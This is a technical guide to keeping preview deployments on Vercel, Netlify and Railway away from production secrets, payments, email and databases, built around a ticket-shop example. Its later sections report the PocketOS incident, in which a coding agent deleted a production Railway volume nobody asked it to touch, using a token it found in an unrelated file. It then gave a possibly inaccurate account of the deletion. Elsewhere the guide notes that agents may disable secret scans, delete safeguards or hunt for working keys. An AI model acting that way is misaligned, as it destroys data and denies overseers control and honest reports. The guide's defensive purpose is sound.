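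A team can also choose to forward events to a preview. Vercel Connect manages connections between applications and services such as Slack. Vercel checks each incoming event and forwards it to up to three trigger destinations, which can include the preview of a particular branch if the team adds it. Chat SDK's *Vercel Connect* lists Slack, Microsoft Teams, GitHub, Linear and Discord among the services whose events a team can forward. Telegram's events go directly to the application.

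Real events are useful for testing because invented ones may leave out unusual cases. But every destination receives every event. Suppose the shop's staff can type "remind concert 12" in Slack to email everyone with a ticket to that concert. If the team adds the preview of `reminder-days` as a second destination, the live shop and the preview will both email every ticket holder.

Errors can lead to even more messages. When a destination responds with a server error such as status 500, Vercel tries up to three times in total. If the preview's code sends all the emails and then crashes, each ticket holder may get three emails from the preview and one from the live shop. The preview's code should therefore record each event as handled before acting on it.

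Adding a destination also lets deployments in that environment request tokens, which are temporary keys for using the connected service. A preview meant only to receive Slack messages can then post them too. If the destination is a branch, the environment is presumably Preview, so other branches' previews would get the same access. Removing the destination doesn't remove this access, so the owner has to edit the project's link to the service separately.

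The command-line tool can grant access even more broadly. If someone connects a service without naming an environment, the tool links production, previews and local development. Naming one limits the connection:

```bash
vercel connect attach slack/test-workspace --environment staging
```

According to Vercel, a deployment in an environment without a link gets an error when it requests a token. Vercel suggests a custom environment to let a staging deployment use a service without enabling it for previews. The safest arrangement for the ticket shop is to connect the custom environment to a separate Slack workspace, where staff type made-up commands.

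Test events can also cause problems in production. If somebody registers the live shop's address for the payment company's test events, a reviewer who pays with an invented card may receive a valid ticket. Stripe's events contain a field called `livemode`, which is false for test payments, so the live shop's code can reject them:

```js
if (inProduction && event.livemode !== true) {
  return new Response("Ignored test event");
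}
```

### Remedies and their limits

Stripe's ordinary secret keys begin with `sk_live_` or `sk_test_`. With a test key, a reviewer can pay with the card number 4242 4242 4242 4242, and other test numbers simulate declined payments and other errors. Test payments, customers and webhooks are separate from live ones. Stripe's terms forbid testing live mode with real card details, which rules out charging the owner's own card and refunding it.

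Test mode works poorly with a full copy of the production database because the copy contains customer IDs, such as `cus_1873`, that don't exist in Stripe's test environment. A purchase with one of those customers' saved cards fails, and an agent that sees the error may look for a key that works. It's better to create a few test customers in Stripe and add their IDs to the preview's database. Test mode also can't show how a real bank will respond to an unusual payment.

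The key's prefix makes a simple safeguard possible:

```js
const key = process.env.STRIPE_KEY ?? "";
if (!inProduction && key.includes("_live_")) {
  throw new Error("Live payment key outside production");
}
```

This stops the application from starting if someone has entered the wrong key by mistake. It doesn't protect against an agent that deletes the check, and most services don't label their keys so clearly.

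A preview can send its email to a capture program such as Mailpit, which stores the messages and displays them on a web page instead of delivering them. A reviewer can then see that the agent's reminder has the wrong date without anyone else receiving it. But Mailpit can't show whether Gmail would treat the message as spam. It also captures only the mail sent to it, so if the shop's code makes requests directly to the email company, the team has to change the code or use the company's own test mode. Captured emails may contain real customers' details, so the page that displays them needs a login.

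A recipient allowlist is a list of the only addresses that may receive messages. It suits a team that wants to see real emails on real phones. The shop could enforce the list in its code:

```js
const allowed = ["owner@ticketshop.example", "tester@ticketshop.example"];
if (!inProduction && !allowed.includes(message.to)) return;
```

This misses anyone copied on an email, as well as emails sent by code that doesn't use this function. A list that the email company enforces is much stronger. Amazon's email service, SES, starts new accounts in a restricted mode that delivers only to addresses the account holder has verified. The owner could open a second account for previews and leave it in that mode. Someone still has to add each new tester, and people on the list may get 25 copies of the same message.

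Some platforms block outgoing mail in previews. Upsun's *Preview environments with production data* describes copying production data into every preview, which would include the 40 unsent reminders. Upsun's built-in mail service is off by default outside production, which reduces the danger. But this doesn't block text messages, payments, or email that the shop sends through an outside company's web API, as many applications do.

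A simulated service is a small program that imitates the real service's responses. It works without a key, costs nothing, and can produce errors on demand, but it includes only the rules its author knew about. For example, Stripe refuses card payments in US dollars below 50 cents. If a discount reduces a ticket to 30 cents, a simple simulation accepts the payment, but Stripe rejects it in the live shop. When the same agent writes both the checkout and the simulation, a misunderstanding about Stripe can end up in both, and the tests will pass.

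For the ticket shop, Stripe's test mode and email capture are the best combination. Simulated services are more useful for the many quick tests an agent runs while still editing the code.

### When a service has no test mode

Some services offer only live accounts. The owner can open a second account for previews, which keeps test sales out of the shop's analytics reports. This works less well for text messages, because the second account can still send them to real customers. A small prepaid balance limits how many it can send. If a message costs one cent and the account holds $2, a faulty preview can send at most 200 texts.

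Push notifications in web browsers have no general test mode either. When a customer agrees to receive them, the shop saves an address for that customer's browser in its database, so a full copy of the database includes it. The shop signs each notification with a private key. If previews use a different key, the browser companies' servers should reject notifications to existing customers, because those customers subscribed with the live key. Reviewers can still subscribe on the preview and receive test notifications on their own devices.

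The shop can also separate writing a message from sending it. Its code saves each message in a database table called an outbox:

```js
await db.outbox.insert({ to: customer.phone, text: "Your concert is tomorrow" });
```

A second program reads the outbox table and sends the messages. It runs only in production and is the only program with the key. In a preview, the message stays in the outbox, where the reviewer or agent can check the recipient and the text. Copying the outbox 25 times doesn't send anything, because the previews don't have the sending program. As a second barrier, an outbound traffic rule can block previews from contacting the text message company.

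Using an outbox takes more work than adding a key, and previews don't test the program that sends the messages. The team can keep that program small, put it in a separate repository that the agent can't change, and test it by sending one message to the owner's phone. An outbox doesn't suit requests that need an immediate answer, such as checking whether a bank accepts a card. If a payment company has no test mode, previews should use a simulation, and a person should supervise the first live payment after release.

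## Who can open a preview, and what can they learn from it?

Unless the hosting platform restricts access, anyone on the internet who opens a preview's address sees what the reviewer sees. In the ticket shop, that might be an unannounced concert, or a page of customers' details that an agent added while looking for a bug. Vercel and Netlify can both require a login for previews, but whether they do so by default depends mainly on when the project or team was created.

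| Project or team | Who can open its previews by default |
|---|---|
| Vercel project created since 2 November 2023 | People with access to the project on Vercel |
| Older Vercel project | Anyone with the address, unless the team has turned protection on |
| Netlify team created since 28 July 2026 on a Free, Personal or Pro plan | The team and people it invites |
| Older Netlify team on one of these plans | Anyone with the address, unless the team has changed the setting |
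| Netlify team on an Enterprise, open-source or legacy plan | Anyone with the address, unless the team has set up a password or login |

The first date comes from Vercel's *Deployment Protection is now enabled by default for new projects* (2023), and the second from Netlify's *Keep projects private by default with project visibility* (2026). For most of its history, Netlify published every new project straight to a public address.

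Vercel's guide to preview addresses still describes them as public by default, which is out of date for most new projects. A team can also choose a different default for its own new projects, including no protection, according to Vercel's *Set team-wide defaults for Deployment Protection*. The simplest way to check whether a preview is public is to open it in a private browser window, which isn't logged in to Vercel. This is worth doing even when the dashboard shows that protection is on, because a user of Vercel's free plan reports in *[Hobby] Standard Protection did not block a CLI Preview deployment* that a preview created from the command line was public anyway. The report is one person's account and doesn't establish a cause.

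### Protection levels and passwords

Vercel calls its access check Deployment Protection. A team chooses which addresses it covers and how visitors prove who they are.

| Level on Vercel | Previews | The shop's public domain |
|---|---|---|
| None | Open | Open |
| Standard Protection | Protected | Open |
| All Deployments | Protected | Protected |
| Only Production Deployments (Enterprise plan) | Open | Protected |

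Standard Protection suits the ticket shop. It also covers the generated addresses of production deployments, so strangers can't use an old, buggy version of the shop. Vercel still supports an older level that protects previews but leaves past production deployments open.

Teams usually restrict access to previews with Vercel Authentication, which is available on every plan and requires visitors to log in to Vercel. Pro teams can use a shared password instead for $20 a month per project. Changing the Vercel Authentication setting affects existing previews immediately, unlike correcting an environment variable. If an agent pushed ten commits on Monday, turning the login requirement on or off changes access to all ten previews.

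People outside the team can still open a preview if a member gives them access. A logged-in Vercel user can request access, and if a member approves, that user can see the latest deployment of one branch. A client who gets access on Monday to look at the seat plan will therefore also see whatever the agent pushes to that branch on Tuesday. A member can also create a shareable link, which works for anyone who has it.

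On Netlify's newer plans, production and previews have separate visibility settings. When the owner makes the finished shop public, its previews stay private unless the owner changes their setting. On the Pro plan, the owner can instead set a shared password for previews only or for the whole site. A client without a Netlify account can then open the preview with the password, but can also forward it to anyone. Netlify recommends a team login for previews.

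Some teams will have reasons to make their previews public anyway. On Netlify's Free and Personal plans, only the owner can view a private project, so showing a preview to a friend means making it public or paying for Pro. Private projects also can't receive webhooks from companies such as Stripe or Slack. A team that wants to test payment events on a preview therefore has to make it public, and should use only test keys and invented customers.

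### How strangers find a preview

Vercel posts preview links in pull request comments, and Netlify does too if the team has turned on deploy notifications. In a public repository, anyone can read those comments.

Some addresses are also easy to guess. Someone who knows that the shop's Netlify site is called `ticketshop` can work out the address of the preview for pull request 42, then try 43. The addresses of previews from Netlify's own agent runs are much harder to guess because they contain a 24-character run number. Vercel's commit addresses are hard to guess too, but its branch addresses are easier because they consist entirely of names, including the branch name.

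A preview's address can reveal something even if the preview has a login, because it can include the branch name. If an agent names its branch `surprise-headliner-june`, anyone who sees the link learns that the shop is preparing to sell tickets for a surprise concert in June. Vercel's *Deployment Protection*, a lesson for developers, gives the example of an unreleased sneaker whose color is in the branch name. The lesson also describes photos of new sneakers leaking from previews that Google had indexed, though it doesn't name a brand or a specific case.

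Netlify uses a `noindex` header to ask search engines not to list Deploy Previews, but the header doesn't stop anyone from opening the page. A long random address isn't a substitute for a login either, because people paste addresses into chats and many programs record them in logs.

### The token that lets tests and agents through

A login also blocks automated tests and agents. As Vercel's *Automated & Agent Access* explains, they receive a login page or a 403 ("Forbidden") error instead of the application. An agent that doesn't recognize the login page may conclude that its own code is broken. Vercel therefore lets a team create a bypass token, a secret that a program sends with its request:

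```bash
curl -H "x-vercel-protection-bypass: THE_TOKEN" \
  https://ticketshop-git-reminder-days-acme.vercel.app/reminders
```

According to Vercel's *Protection Bypass for Automation*, a token used to test one branch works on every deployment in the project until someone revokes it. It also lets through requests that bot checks or Vercel's firewall would normally block, but it doesn't bypass the defenses Vercel uses during an active attack. If a stranger obtains the token and one of Monday's forgotten previews still uses the production database, they can open that preview and place orders.

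Vercel also puts one token into the project's deployments as a setting called `VERCEL_AUTOMATION_BYPASS_SECRET`. Code on any branch can read it, so a mistake in one preview can expose a token that opens all the others.

Some services, including Stripe and Slack, can't add a header to their webhooks. For these, the team can put the token in the address:

```text
https://ticketshop-git-reminder-days-acme.vercel.app/api/payment-events?x-vercel-protection-bypass=THE_TOKEN
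```

Putting the token in the URL makes it easier to leak, since servers often log full addresses. An agent that pastes a working link into a public pull request could also publish the token. Vercel recommends sending the token in a header wherever possible, and using a separate token for each agent or test system so that the team can revoke one without interrupting the rest.

A team can avoid handling the token by using the `vercel curl` command, which supplies it automatically. Vercel's newer Trusted Sources feature instead accepts short-lived identity tokens from projects and outside services the team has approved. These are less useful to a thief because they soon expire. Vercel also lets a team exempt one preview domain from protection, but anyone can then open that domain, and Vercel advises against doing this just to let an agent in.

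### Where a secret can appear

Even a visitor who can't log in to the shop's hosting account may be able to read its keys if the preview's code gives them away. One way is through the files that the build makes for the browser. Suppose an agent writes checkout code that runs in the browser and finds that `STRIPE_KEY` is empty there. Next.js keeps ordinary settings out of browser files on purpose. The agent asks the owner to enter the same key under a different name:

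```js
// Empty in the browser
const before = process.env.STRIPE_KEY;

// The build replaces this with the actual key
const after = process.env.NEXT_PUBLIC_STRIPE_KEY;
```

The key is now in a JavaScript file that every visitor's browser downloads. If the owner entered the live secret key, anyone who opens the preview can copy it and use it without going through the shop. The agent should have used Stripe's publishable key, which is meant for browsers and can't do what the secret key can.

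Build logs can also expose a project's settings, since an agent trying to find out why a build fails may add a line that prints them. Vercel's *Security settings* explains that only team members can see build logs and source code, even if the preview itself is public. But a team can include many people, and an agent that reads the log sends its contents to the company that runs the AI model.

Vercel has also hidden some secrets in build logs since July. It replaces a value with `[REDACTED]` if the team has marked it as sensitive and it has at least 32 characters (Healey, 2026, *Build logs now redact Sensitive Environment Variable values*). The shop's `DATABASE_URL`, `postgres://shop:PASSWORD@live-db/tickets`, has 40 characters, so Vercel would hide it. But if a build script prints only the password, it probably stays readable because the log doesn't contain the full value. Netlify also masks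 sensitive values in its deploy logs by default.

A server function can put a secret in its response too. An agent trying to fix a connection problem might write this:

```js
try {
  await db.connect();
} catch (error) {
  return new Response(`Cannot reach ${process.env.DATABASE_URL}`, { status: 500 });
}
```

When the database goes down, the page shows every visitor a message containing the database password. A reviewer won't notice the problem by clicking through the preview while the database is working, because the message doesn't appear.

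### Secret scanning and write-only values

Netlify searches the repository's code and the finished build for values the team has marked as secret. It looks for each value in plain text, base64 and URI encoding, and skips values of four characters or fewer. If it finds one, the build fails before the preview goes online. This would catch the `NEXT_PUBLIC_STRIPE_KEY` mistake if the team had marked the original key as secret. A second check, smart detection, looks for text that resembles a secret even if nobody has marked it.

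The scan can't find the faulty error message, because the code contains only the name `DATABASE_URL`. The password appears when the function runs, after the scan has finished. A team can also turn the scan off with the `SECRETS_SCAN_ENABLED` setting, or exclude particular files and names. These options are useful for false alarms, but an agent told to make the build pass may try them too. Reviewers should look for settings that begin with `SECRETS_SCAN` in the agent's changes, including in `netlify.toml`.

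Write-only values address a different risk, that people will read secrets in the dashboard. Vercel now asks whether each new setting is Config or Secret. According to Vercel's *Environment variables now use Config and Secret types*, members can read a Config value after saving it, but can only replace or delete a Secret. An intruder who takes over a colleague's account, or an agent with access to the project's settings, can't simply look up a live payment key saved as a Secret. Netlify's secret values work similarly, except that values for local development stay readable.

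The Secret type doesn't protect a setting whose name begins with `NEXT_PUBLIC_`, because the dashboard hides the value but the files sent to the browser still contain it. Vercel recommends the Config type for these settings, which makes it clear that the value isn't secret.

Both platforms also have rules that make it harder to give previews a production secret by accident. Netlify requires a team to choose the deploy contexts for each value it marks as secret. Vercel's *Config and Secret environment variables* describes an optional policy that requires a Secret to have a different value in production than in any other environment. This stops the owner from entering the same live payment key for production and previews. The policy presumably can't detect when two different values give the same access, so it would allow two different passwords for the production database.

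Neither scanning nor write-only storage can keep a secret from code that needs it. To charge a card, the server function has to send the payment company the real key, so the platform has to give the function a readable copy. The function can then send that copy anywhere. Suppose the agent copies the shop's payment code to write a request to the analytics company, and forgets to change one line:

```js
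await fetch("https://analytics.example/events", {
  method: "POST",
  headers: { Authorization: `Bearer ${process.env.STRIPE_KEY}` },
});
```

Each time this code runs, the analytics company receives the payment key. Netlify's scan finds only the setting's name, and the owner still can't read the key in the dashboard. An outbound traffic rule could block the request, but only if the preview has no other reason to contact the company. Giving the preview a test key is more reliable because the company then receives a key that can't charge anyone.

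### Pull requests from strangers

If the ticket shop's repository is public, anyone can copy it, change the code and open a pull request. To create a preview, the platform has to run the stranger's code, starting with the build. If the build has access to the shop's secrets, the stranger can get them without the team merging anything.

Netlify calls these untrusted deploys. They include changes from bots and automated services outside the Netlify team, so an agent working under an unrecognized account may count as a stranger. For projects with public repositories, the team chooses one of three policies:

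| Netlify's policy | What happens when a stranger opens a pull request |
|---|---|
| Require approval (the default) | The build waits until a member of the project approves it |
| Deploy without sensitive variables | The build starts automatically, without the values that Netlify has identified as sensitive |
| Deploy without restrictions | The build starts automatically with all the preview's values |

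With the default, the person who approves the build should read the changed code first, including the build scripts and any new libraries, because the code will already have run by the time they can open the preview to judge the change.

The middle policy is convenient for a project with many outside contributors, but it depends on Netlify recognizing every secret. Netlify identifies them partly by a setting's name and the form of its value, and also includes anything the team has marked as secret. Seg-fault's *Abusing Netlify Functions* reports a gap in this policy that could expose secrets, and says that Netlify didn't consider it a security issue. Netlify's current documentation doesn't mention a fix, so requiring approval is the safer choice for a project with valuable secrets.

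Vercel's fork protection requires a team member to authorize a deployment from a fork, which is closest to Netlify's default. Vercel says this requirement protects environment variables and the project's OIDC token, a short-lived proof of identity that other services may accept in place of a password. A team can turn the protection off, but Vercel advises reviewing the project's environment variables and `vercel.json` configuration file first.

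These rules don't cover most of the shop's own agents, which push branches directly to the team's repository. Their code usually builds automatically with all the preview's settings before anyone has read it. Keeping production secrets out of previews protects against both strangers and agents.

### The Vercel incident of April 2026

An intruder can also get secrets from the platform that stores them. On 19 April, Vercel disclosed that someone had gained access to some of its internal systems. According to the company's security bulletin, the attack began at Context.ai, whose AI tool a Vercel employee used. The attacker went on to take over the employee's Google account and used it to get into their Vercel account. From there, the attacker reached other internal systems and decrypted some customers' environment variables.

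The attacker read variables that Vercel classed as "non-sensitive", which meant only that Vercel stored them in a form it could turn back into readable text. Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026), a security company's analysis published the day after the disclosure, points out that developers had to mark each variable as sensitive themselves, so an unmarked database password counted as "non-sensitive". Trend Micro estimates that a project commonly has 10 to 30 variables, so a company with 50 projects could have 500 to 1,500, though some hold only ordinary values such as the shop's name.

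Vercel first identified a limited group of affected customers, then a small number of additional accounts. It also found some accounts with signs of a separate compromise that didn't appear to have started on its systems. Working with GitHub, Microsoft and others, it confirmed that the attacker hadn't tampered with the code packages Vercel publishes. Vercel closed the incident on 16 October.

Vercel told customers to replace any secret that wasn't marked as sensitive, check their activity logs, look for suspicious deployments, set Deployment Protection to at least Standard, and replace their bypass tokens. Later in April, Vercel's command-line tool began marking new production and preview variables as sensitive by default. The company introduced the choice between Config and Secret after that.

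The attacker didn't get in through a preview, and requiring a login on every preview wouldn't have stopped this attack. But previews can add readable copies of a secret. Suppose the ticket shop's owner had marked the live payment key as sensitive for production, but a colleague had entered the same key for previews without marking it. The attacker could have read the preview's copy and used it to charge customers.

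## Can an agent reach production directly while it works on a preview?

An agent can reach production while it works on a preview if it has a login or token that works there. The preview's settings determine what the branch's code can do when the platform runs it, but they don't affect commands the agent runs in a terminal. Even if the ticket shop gave every preview an empty database and test keys, an agent on the owner's laptop could still delete the real orders with the owner's login.

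| What acts on production | Where it comes from | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| The preview's code | The branch | The preview's settings |
| The agent's terminal | The computer the agent runs on | The files, programs and network access on that computer |
| A command-line login | The owner logged in to the hosting platform earlier | The owner's rights on the platform |
| A platform token | A file, a setting or a connected tool | The rights that someone gave the token |

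A token for getting past a preview's login page lets an agent open pages but, unlike a platform token, doesn't let it change the project.

### Production settings on the developer's machine

After a developer logs in to a platform's command-line tool, the tool saves the login and uses it for later commands, including an agent's. Vercel documents two commands that bring production's settings to the developer's machine:

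```bash
# Save production's settings in a file
vercel pull --environment=production

# Run a local program with production's settings, without saving them
vercel env run -e production -- npm run build
```

Vercel suggests the first for checking that the values are correct and the second for testing an application locally. But an agent can easily choose the wrong environment. Many test programs start by emptying the database so that every test begins with the same data:

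```bash
vercel env run -e preview -- npm test      # empties the test database
vercel env run -e production -- npm test   # empties the live database
```

Neither command creates a deployment, so someone who looks for the cause in Vercel's list of deployments won't find it.

The second command can do this damage only if it can read the database address. Members can't retrieve a value the team saved as Secret. In Vercel Community's *Environment variables not persisting*, a user downloaded three production values and got empty text for each, and a reply suggested that they might be sensitive variables. `vercel env run` presumably has the same limit. If the shop's `DATABASE_URL` is a Secret, the tests should fail to connect and leave the orders intact.

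Settings that come from an integration, such as a rented database, are harder to protect. According to Vercel, a team has to disconnect the database from all its projects and replace the passwords before it can make these settings Secret. In April, a user of Doppler, a service that stores secrets and copies them to Vercel, asked on the Vercel Community forum how to make the copies sensitive. A Vercel employee replied that the company was adding support for one outside service at a time. As a workaround, he suggested downloading the values with `vercel env pull` and entering them again by hand, which works only because the command can read them.

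A Secret also doesn't stop an agent from replacing or deleting the value:

```bash
vercel env remove DATABASE_URL --environment production --yes
```

Vercel normally asks for confirmation, but `--yes` skips the question. The live shop keeps working at first, because existing deployments keep their old settings. If the agent runs this command on Monday and the team next publishes a change on Thursday, the shop loses access to its database on Thursday, and the team will probably blame the new code.

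An agent can also use a secret without reading it. If the agent's login is allowed to deploy to production, the agent can add `--prod` to the deploy command, and the branch's code then runs with the live payment key. A new project's first deployment goes to production even without `--prod`.

Railway, another hosting platform, calls its write-only values sealed variables. Railway says its command-line tool doesn't supply them to local programs, and the platform doesn't copy them into the environments it creates for pull requests. Sealing a production password therefore protects it from the agent's terminal and the preview's code. Nobody can unseal a value later, so the owner should keep a copy in a password manager.

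### What a Netlify agent run can read and publish

An agent that runs on Netlify's computers can't search the owner's laptop for old tokens, but it can read any token saved in the project's files. Netlify promises to hide API keys from agents, but its *Quickstart for Agent Runners* doesn't list what a run can read. Since the agent's code can pass on any setting it receives, it's safest to assume that a run can obtain every value that its preview gets.

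Team Owners, Developers, Content Editors and Publishers can all start a run. A colleague who normally edits concert descriptions could therefore ask an agent to rewrite the payment code.

If a project is connected to GitHub, the shop can use GitHub's rules to require a second person's approval for the merge that publishes a change. A project without Git has no such merge, so the rule can't be applied there. The approval rule alone is reason enough to connect an application that handles payments to GitHub. The quickstart also describes deploying a new build from a zip file instead of using the Publish button. Whoever does this has to check that the file contains the version they reviewed.

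### The PocketOS deletion of April 2026

PocketOS is a small company whose software manages reservations, payments and vehicles for car rental businesses. The AI Incident Database dates the deletion of its production database to 24 April 2026. The company's founder described the deletion on X the next day. According to Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

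The agent was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment when it encountered a credential mismatch. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it decided to fix the problem by deleting a Railway volume, the disk space where a database keeps its files. It looked for a token that would let it do this and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains from the command line. The agent used it to send a single request to Railway's API, the interface through which programs control the platform:

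```graphql
mutation { volumeDelete(volumeId: "3d2c42fb-...") }
```

In nine seconds, the production database was gone, and so, as far as Crane could see, were the volume's backups.

The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would be "scoped to staging only". As with the Replit agent's account of the deletion it made, this may not be the real cause. *Learnings from when an AI agent goes rogue*, an interview with Crane by the software vendor ServiceNow, recommends relying on session logs instead. But such a guess would be wrong, because the request contains a volume's ID and no environment, so only the token could have limited it to staging. Crane's post doesn't explain how the agent came to use the production volume's ID.

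Railway does separate environments in other ways. For example, programs in staging can't reach programs in production over its private network, so faulty staging code couldn't have connected to the production database by this route. The agent instead used a token that covered both environments to ask Railway to delete the disk.

### How much PocketOS recovered

Crane first restored a three-month-old backup. On Saturday, people arrived to collect rental cars, and the businesses had no record of their bookings. He spent the day helping the businesses reconstruct reservations from Stripe payments, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, he wrote that Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data.

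The evidence favors a full recovery of PocketOS's data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reproduces a post in which Crane announces that Railway has recovered the data. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says the customer is back "with all their data". Techzine reports that PocketOS couldn't fully recover the past few months' data, which fits Crane's first post but contradicts these later statements.

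Crane says restoring the data took 30 minutes, and *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026) quotes Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, saying the same. But Cooper counts from when he and Crane got in touch, not from the deletion. By then, PocketOS's customers had already worked through a Saturday without their records.

According to Railway's documentation, wiping a volume deletes its backups, so Crane had concluded that they were lost. Abdelwahab explains that the deletion made the backups look unavailable, but Railway also keeps copies elsewhere for disasters such as a hardware failure. The data survived, but Crane couldn't restore it without Railway's help.

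### What Railway changed

Railway's dashboard already delayed deletions by 48 hours so that users could cancel them, but the API deleted volumes immediately. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), published on 1 May, announced the same 48-hour delay for the API. Railway also began delaying the deletion of backups and promised to review how it presents the choice of token.

The delay would have let Crane cancel the deletion himself, but it is less helpful if nobody notices in time. If an agent deletes a rarely used database at 18:00 on Friday and someone looks for it at 9:00 on Monday, 63 hours have passed. The delay also covers only the deletion of the volume, so an agent with the database password can still delete every order with an SQL statement.

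Crane wants platforms to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete, and suggests typing the volume's name or approving the deletion by text message or email. But an agent can type a name as easily as it can send the original request. A message to the owner's phone is a better barrier if the agent can't read it, but it would interrupt legitimate scripts, such as those that delete the databases of old previews. Delaying the deletion lets those scripts work and still leaves time to correct a mistake, so it is the better default for an API.

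PocketOS's agent was working in a staging environment, a long-lived test copy, rather than in a preview of one branch. But it didn't reach production through staging's code or settings, so it would have found the same token in the same file while working on a preview. Previews may even make this behavior more common, because a new preview often has a missing or mismatched key, and an agent told to make the preview work may look for another key.

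### Would a narrower token have helped?

Crane writes that every Railway token is "effectively root", meaning it gives full control. According to Abdelwahab, Crane's own token did have access to everything in the account. But an older version of Railway's *Public API Reference* already describes project tokens that work in only one environment. Abdelwahab concedes that the page for creating tokens didn't make the right choice obvious.

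Railway's *Public API* lists the current types. The last column applies them to an agent that tries to delete the production volume while working in staging.

| Credential the agent finds | What it can reach | Could it delete the production volume? |
|---|---|---|
| Account token | Everything its owner can access, in every workspace | Yes, if the owner can |
| Workspace token | Every project in one workspace | Yes, if production is there |
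| Project token for production | The production environment of one project | Probably |
| Project token for staging | The staging environment of one project | No |
| OAuth token with viewer access | The projects that the user selected | No |

A Railway workspace is a space that a team shares. OAuth is a standard way for a user to give a program limited access through a browser.

A project token is limited to one environment but not to particular kinds of action. A staging token would therefore have prevented the deletion, but a production token might not have, even if Crane had meant to use it only for domains. In the Railway forum thread *API Token Read Only Access*, mariocodesforfun asked for a read-only token. The reply was that tokens should inherit the rights of the user who creates them, so a team could invite a user with fewer rights and create the token from that account. OAuth now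 provides a more direct way to limit access, with separate viewer, member and admin levels for projects.

Some ways of restricting people don't restrict tokens. On Railway's larger contracts, an administrator can hide the production project from most colleagues. According to Railway's *Access groups*, a workspace token still gives access to that project, because it belongs to the workspace rather than a person. Railway advises treating such a token like administrator access.

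### Separate and short-lived logins

Moving production to a second workspace protects it from a workspace token for the first, but not from an account token if the owner belongs to both workspaces. To guard against an account token, the owner needs a second account that alone can change production, and should log in to it only where the agent can't use the saved login. Switching accounts to fix a typo is inconvenient for someone who runs a shop alone, but the second account is a good precaution for anyone who lets an agent run commands without asking.

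Short-lived credentials help with tokens that people forget. Railway's OAuth access tokens expire after an hour, so one that Crane had left in a file weeks earlier would have been useless to the agent. They would also be less useful to thieves like those who stole customers' keys in October, according to iTnews' *App hoster Railway attackers ran up US$740,000 on stolen AI keys*. But the PocketOS deletion took only nine seconds, so an agent could do the same damage long before a token expired. An application can also ask for a refresh token, which obtains new access tokens, and leaving that in a file would bring back much of the original problem. An expiry time therefore works best together with a narrow scope.

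Railway offers agents a remote MCP server, which provides tools for managing projects on the platform. The user logs in through a browser and selects which workspaces and projects the agent can reach, and the agent's tokens are short-lived. Abdelwahab's claim that predefined tools make it "not possible for an agent to go rogue" is too strong for an agent that also has a terminal. PocketOS's agent wrote its own request using a token from a file, and giving it other tools would not have prevented that.

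For agents on a user's own machine, Railway recommends its command-line tool. The agent then works with the user's login, so its permissions depend on the user's role. An Editor can deploy and change a project's settings but can't delete services or the project, while a Viewer can't deploy or see environment variables. If the shop's owner has full rights, giving the agent a separate Editor account is safer, though it could still disrupt production by changing a setting.

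Often, the agent needs no platform login. Vercel and Netlify can build a preview when the agent pushes a branch or opens a pull request, and Railway can create an environment for a pull request. The agent then needs a credential for the repository, test keys, and perhaps a token to open the preview. Running it in a container that holds only the repository and these credentials keeps it away from tokens elsewhere on the laptop. The team must first remove any tokens from the repository and its history, because Git keeps old versions of deleted files.

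This arrangement works on all three platforms, whatever kinds of token they offer. The agent can no longer add a missing setting or restart a failed build by itself, so the owner has to do these jobs by hand. For a small shop, that extra work is reasonable in exchange for keeping the agent's mistakes out of production.

### Keeping publishing with people

An agent with no platform login can still change production if it can push to `main`, because the platform may deploy its commit with all the production settings. Railway's *Environment RBAC* describes restricted environments, an Enterprise feature that hides production's variables and logs from everyone except administrators. Other members can still deploy to production with a Git push, so an agent that can't look up production's payment key could publish a function that uses it.

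The ticket shop should protect `main` on GitHub so that changes need a person's approval before they reach it. The rule should also cover administrators, because an agent that uses the owner's GitHub login has the owner's right to bypass it. Giving the agent its own GitHub account shows who wrote each change and prevents the agent from approving other people's pull requests as the owner.

On Railway, giving the agent a separate GitHub account can also stop its pushes from deploying without approval. If that account isn't linked to a Railway account, any deployment it triggers waits until a project member approves it. This doesn't help if the agent pushes with the owner's login. A team can also turn off automatic deployments for a service and start each one by hand.

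Agents can sometimes bypass GitHub by uploading code from the command line. One of the three policies in Railway's *Guardrails* blocks such uploads and allows deployments only from GitHub organizations that the team has approved. It also applies to administrators, so an agent can't get around it with an administrator's login. The other two policies restrict public addresses and connections, and none of the three prevents an agent from deleting a volume. Railway offers these policies only on larger contracts.

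For projects without Git, Netlify has a separate publishing permission that the owner can reserve for people. On Vercel, a person can approve a staged production deployment before customers see it. This protects customers from a faulty page, but it doesn't protect the database from faulty code, because the staged version already uses production settings. To protect both, a person has to approve the change before it is merged.

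### Diagnosing production faults without full access

These restrictions make some faults harder to investigate. Suppose two customers have tickets for seat F14, and the owner asks an agent to find out why. The preview's invented data has no duplicate orders, so the agent can't reproduce the fault there. If it can't see the live orders or the error logs either, it may have to guess the cause.

The agent needs to read a few facts about the two orders, but it doesn't need to change them or know who the customers are. The owner can create a view, a saved query that works like a table, and a database role that can read only the view:

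```sql
CREATE VIEW order_check AS
SELECT id, concert_id, seat, created_at FROM orders;

GRANT SELECT ON order_check TO agent_reader;
```

If the two orders arrived half a second apart, the agent might suspect that the code checks whether a seat is free in one step and saves the order in another. It can then reproduce the problem on the preview by sending two orders at once. The role can't delete the orders or read customers' email addresses, as long as the owner gives it no other permissions.

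Railway's viewer-level OAuth access gives an agent read-only access to platform data for chosen projects. But an agent can't read the logs of a restricted production environment without an administrator's access, so an administrator may have to copy the relevant lines for it. Railway suggests keeping an unrestricted staging environment that resembles production for debugging. This helps with many faults, but not those that depend on real orders. Logs can also contain names and addresses, which the administrator should remove before sharing the logs with the agent.

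Read access helps little when the fault is in a secret itself, because an agent can't compare two passwords that it isn't allowed to see. It can still report that the database rejected a password and name the setting that the code used, so that a person can replace the value. PocketOS's agent could also have reported the problem and stopped there.

The objection is strongest when the shop goes down at night and nobody is awake to approve a repair. The team could give a separate program permission to restore the shop's previous deployment, and let the agent start that program without giving the agent the platform login. Restoring an older version can fail if the database has changed since, and it won't repair damaged data. But it lets the agent handle one common emergency without being able to delete the database.

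## How can a team test what a preview can reach?

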